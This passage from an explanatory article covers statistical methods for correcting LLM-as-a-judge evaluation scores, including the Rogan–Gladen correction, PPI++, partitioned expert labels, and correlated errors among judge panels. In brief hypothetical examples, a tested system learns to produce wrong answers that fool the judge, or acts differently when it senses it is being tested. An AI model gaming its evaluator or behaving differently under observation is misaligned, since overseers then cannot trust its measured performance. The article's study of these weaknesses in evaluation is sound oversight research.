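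Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use such intervals to improve the point estimate instead. Their method finds the pass rate and the two error rates that best explain both the human labels and the judge's other verdicts. With few labels, an unrestricted search can settle on implausible error rates, so they confine each rate to an interval estimated from the labelled answers. An interval that is too narrow may exclude the true rate and bias the result, while one that is too wide has little effect. They use 75% intervals, accepting a fairly high risk of excluding the true rate to get a steadier estimate. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for answers on which the judge is more or less confident lowered it by up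 to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

### Uncertainty in the corrected score

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected rate with an interval that reflects both the limited number of test answers and the limited number of human labels. Leaving aside small-sample adjustments, its variance is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × g(1 − g)/m₁ ] / J²

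Here p is the reported rate from n verdicts and t is the corrected rate. The judge accepts a share f of the m₀ answers that people labelled bad and a share g of the m₁ that they labelled good. With 1,000 verdicts from the judge above and human labels for 80 bad and 120 good answers, the corrected rate is 60% plus or minus 8 points. More verdicts alone, even an unlimited number, would reduce the margin only to 6.8 points.

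But the margin would also be 6.8 points if the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers, so the judge would have added nothing. Lee and colleagues find that, when the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to do better than human labels alone. At 10% each, the judge helps only for systems whose true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

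As with the backward correction in training, a small J magnifies the noise. Halving J doubles the margin of error if everything else stays the same.

The correction can produce impossible results when samples are very small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also fails when a judge misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula cannot turn a reported rate of zero into a positive one, whatever error rates are used.

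It is hard to estimate how often a rare failure occurs, even with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper then used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were the same throughout. Three mistakes in 94 is a rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could easily be between 1% and 9%. If the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 4.5%. A developer estimating how often a model gives a rare kind of dangerous answer would have the same difficulty.

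### Combining human labels with AI verdicts

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the test answers, this wastes information, because the share of good answers in the sample is also an estimate of the true rate.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information. It starts with the judge's average verdict on a large set of answers. It then adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the labelled sample:

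estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge accepts 62% of 10,000 answers. People label another 200 answers, chosen at random, and accept 58% of them, while the judge accepts 61% of the same 200. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 3 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 62% − 3% = 59%.

This works well when people and the judge usually agree, because the difference between their verdicts then varies less than the human verdicts do. A bad judge could make the corrected estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by averaging the two estimates with the weights that minimise the variance. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, PPI++ uses only the human labels.

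For the judge who accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, these are the margins with 200 random human labels and practically unlimited AI verdicts:

| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 |
| The same with the best weight (PPI++) | ±4.8 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

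The extra precision of PPI++ depends on the labeled sample being representative. Suppose the developer reuses labels from a harder test on which only 30% of answers were good. The judge would have accepted 41% of those answers, which is 11 percentage points too many, so the estimate for the new test would be 62% − 11% = 51% instead of 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 60% if the judge's two error rates were the same on both tests. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. When people can label a fresh random sample of the answers being tested, there is little reason to give up the precision of PPI++.

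### How many labels can a judge save?

In the table, PPI++ reduces the margin from 6.8 points to 4.8, about as much as doubling the number of human labels would. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this gain is close to the most a developer can get when testing the best new systems.

They first show that no unbiased method can multiply the value of randomly sampled labels by more than

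1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is almost exactly 0.5, so the factor is 2. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts match the truth no more often than the tested system is right. With such a judge, 200 human labels are never worth more than 400, however many AI verdicts the developer collects.

A judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers can still be wrong in half of its rejections. If a new system is also right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers the judge rejects 9 of the 90 good ones and 9 of the 10 bad ones. Combining its verdicts with 200 labels gives an estimate about as precise as 328 labels would give alone. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed. The agreement rates that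 developers often quote for AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how useful the judges are.

Skipping the human labels can put systems in the wrong order, as well as making their scores imprecise. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing a system's answers with its own, and 80 of its own are right. System A gets those 80 right and 5 of the others, while system B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. The judge also marks a wrong answer as correct when it made the same mistake itself, so A scores 80 + 15 = 95 and B scores 80 + 5 = 85, even though B got more questions right. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when there are only two possible answers and all the tested systems are right wherever the judge is right.

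They also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots' answers. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a far weaker one, and on MMLU it was often much lower. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor, but not above two for systems near the frontier.

The limit can be higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a developer has plenty of data for training a specialised checker. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the theoretical limit rises from 2 to 8. Choosing more selectively which answers people label might also help, though Dorner and colleagues found that it seldom made a large difference for the best systems. But people most want an AI judge's help in overseeing new systems that may be better than any available judge.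 Oversight is hardest for those systems, and the judge can't replace most of the human labelling.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single person can supply the human labels. A difficult medical case might need a cardiologist, an oncologist and several other specialists, none of whom can name the disease alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to test a system when each expert can recognise only one of the possible answers.

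For a question with K options, the developer picks one option at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is right. If the expert confirms it, the developer has an ordinary label. Otherwise, the developer knows only that this option is wrong. On the questions of the second kind, the developer counts how often the system avoided the option that the expert ruled out. Call this share q. The system's accuracy A is then

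A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, a system might answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time. It always avoids the ruled-out option when it is right, and avoids it two times out of three when it is wrong, because the expert ruled out one of the three wrong options at random. So q = 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, the system's true accuracy.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a judge that accepts every right answer and two thirds of wrong ones. The judge's J is only 1/3, but the developer knows the error rates without calibration because they follow from how the developer chose the expert. The system also can't learn to cause the false positives, since the choice is random.

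A small J makes each label less informative. It takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of these labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example, and 71 times with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore combine them with any available ordinary labels, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. On a test that asked which of 16 industries a Japanese financial report came from, the combination reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 2.9 points to 2.6. On medical abstracts, where the system was right about 70% of the time, the standard deviation fell from 0.96 points to 0.73.

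In these tests, Yin and colleagues generated the experts' replies from the answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so the experts never made mistakes. The formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1, so if experts' mistakes lowered q by one point, the estimated accuracy would fall by 3 points with four options and by 15 with sixteen. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems could be put in this form. For example, the engineers responsible for each part of a product could be asked whether a fault comes from their part.

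### One correction for two systems

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every system. This is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. This assumption fails for a system that has learned to exploit the judge.

Suppose the developer measured the judge's usual acceptance rates, 90% for correct answers and 20% for wrong ones, on an old system that is right 60% of the time. A new system is right only 50% of the time, but it has learned to give wrong answers that look right to the judge, which accepts half of them. Its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Applying the old correction gives (0.70 − 0.20)/0.70 = 71%. The new system therefore appears to be 11 points better than the old one when it is actually 10 points worse. The corrected score is also slightly further from the true 50% than the uncorrected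 pass rate was.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this bias. If the judge accepts an extra share a of the new system's good answers and an extra share b of its bad ones, the corrected rate is wrong by

[ t × a + (1 − t) × b ] / J

where t is the new system's true rate and J comes from the old system. Here the bias is (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3)/0.7, or about 21 points.

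A more cautious developer could assume only that the judge accepts between 20% and 50% of the new system's bad answers. The new system's true rate of good answers would then lie between 50% and 71%. That range includes the old system's 60%, so the developer would not conclude that the new system is better. This works only if the developer thought to allow for a false-positive rate as high as 50%, and that rate can change a great deal. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a verifier whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger.

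The judge can also treat systems differently when neither has learned to exploit it. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right one. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It also accepted 60% or more of the bad answers from either model. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate, but most methods didn't show this:

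| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong result much worse, and its interval did not reveal the error. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

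On mathematics questions, the difference in the judge's J between the two models could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the two models were practically equal. A developer who finds no clear difference in J therefore can't assume that a shared correction is safe, especially when the systems perform similarly.

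Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes corrected scores state how they calibrated the judge and report both error rates, J, and the difference in J between systems, all with intervals. If J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for describing AI judges, including what harm a misleading evaluation could do.

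Labelling fresh answers from each system protects against most of these problems. But any calibration is weaker if a system responds to signs that it is being tested, since the answers people label may then differ from those it gives in ordinary use.

### What agreement between judges can reveal

A developer with several judges and no human labels might try to estimate the judges' accuracy from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. It first treats the majority verdict on each answer as correct and measures each judge's error rates against it. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be good, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps with the updated estimates until they stop changing.

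A simple case shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first and second will agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for these pairs, in the same order. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the first judge. So 2a − 1 = 0.8, and the first judge's accuracy is 90%. The developer can work this out without knowing whether any answer was good, assuming only that the judges do better than chance.

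The calculation fails badly if judges share their errors. Suppose two of the judges are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge 66% of the time. The calculation then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the third judge, which is the best of the three, an accuracy of 66%. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement alone can't reveal a shared error.

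### Why nine judges can be worth two

AI judges do share many errors, even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

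k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The same arithmetic limits ensembles of reward models. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who sees nine judges agree could easily be far too confident in their verdict.

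Using judges from different model families helped surprisingly little. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. The panel also had only about two effective votes when choosing the better of two chatbot answers, although it was right 92.7% of the time on that task.

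People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But this can't explain the whole effect, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem. Weighting judges by their known accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%, though it helped slightly on a test with two possible answers.

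*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which ten judges gave as much information as 3.51 independent ones. Treating their votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of 2.85, so a correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

A developer can still use a panel by treating its majority verdict as the verdict of one judge and comparing it with human labels. The measured error rates then include shared errors, and neither the Rogan–Gladen correction nor prediction-powered inference requires the members' errors to be independent. But the developer needs nine verdicts on every answer, and in Kohli's tests the best single judge did about as well or better. Identifying the best judge also requires human labels.
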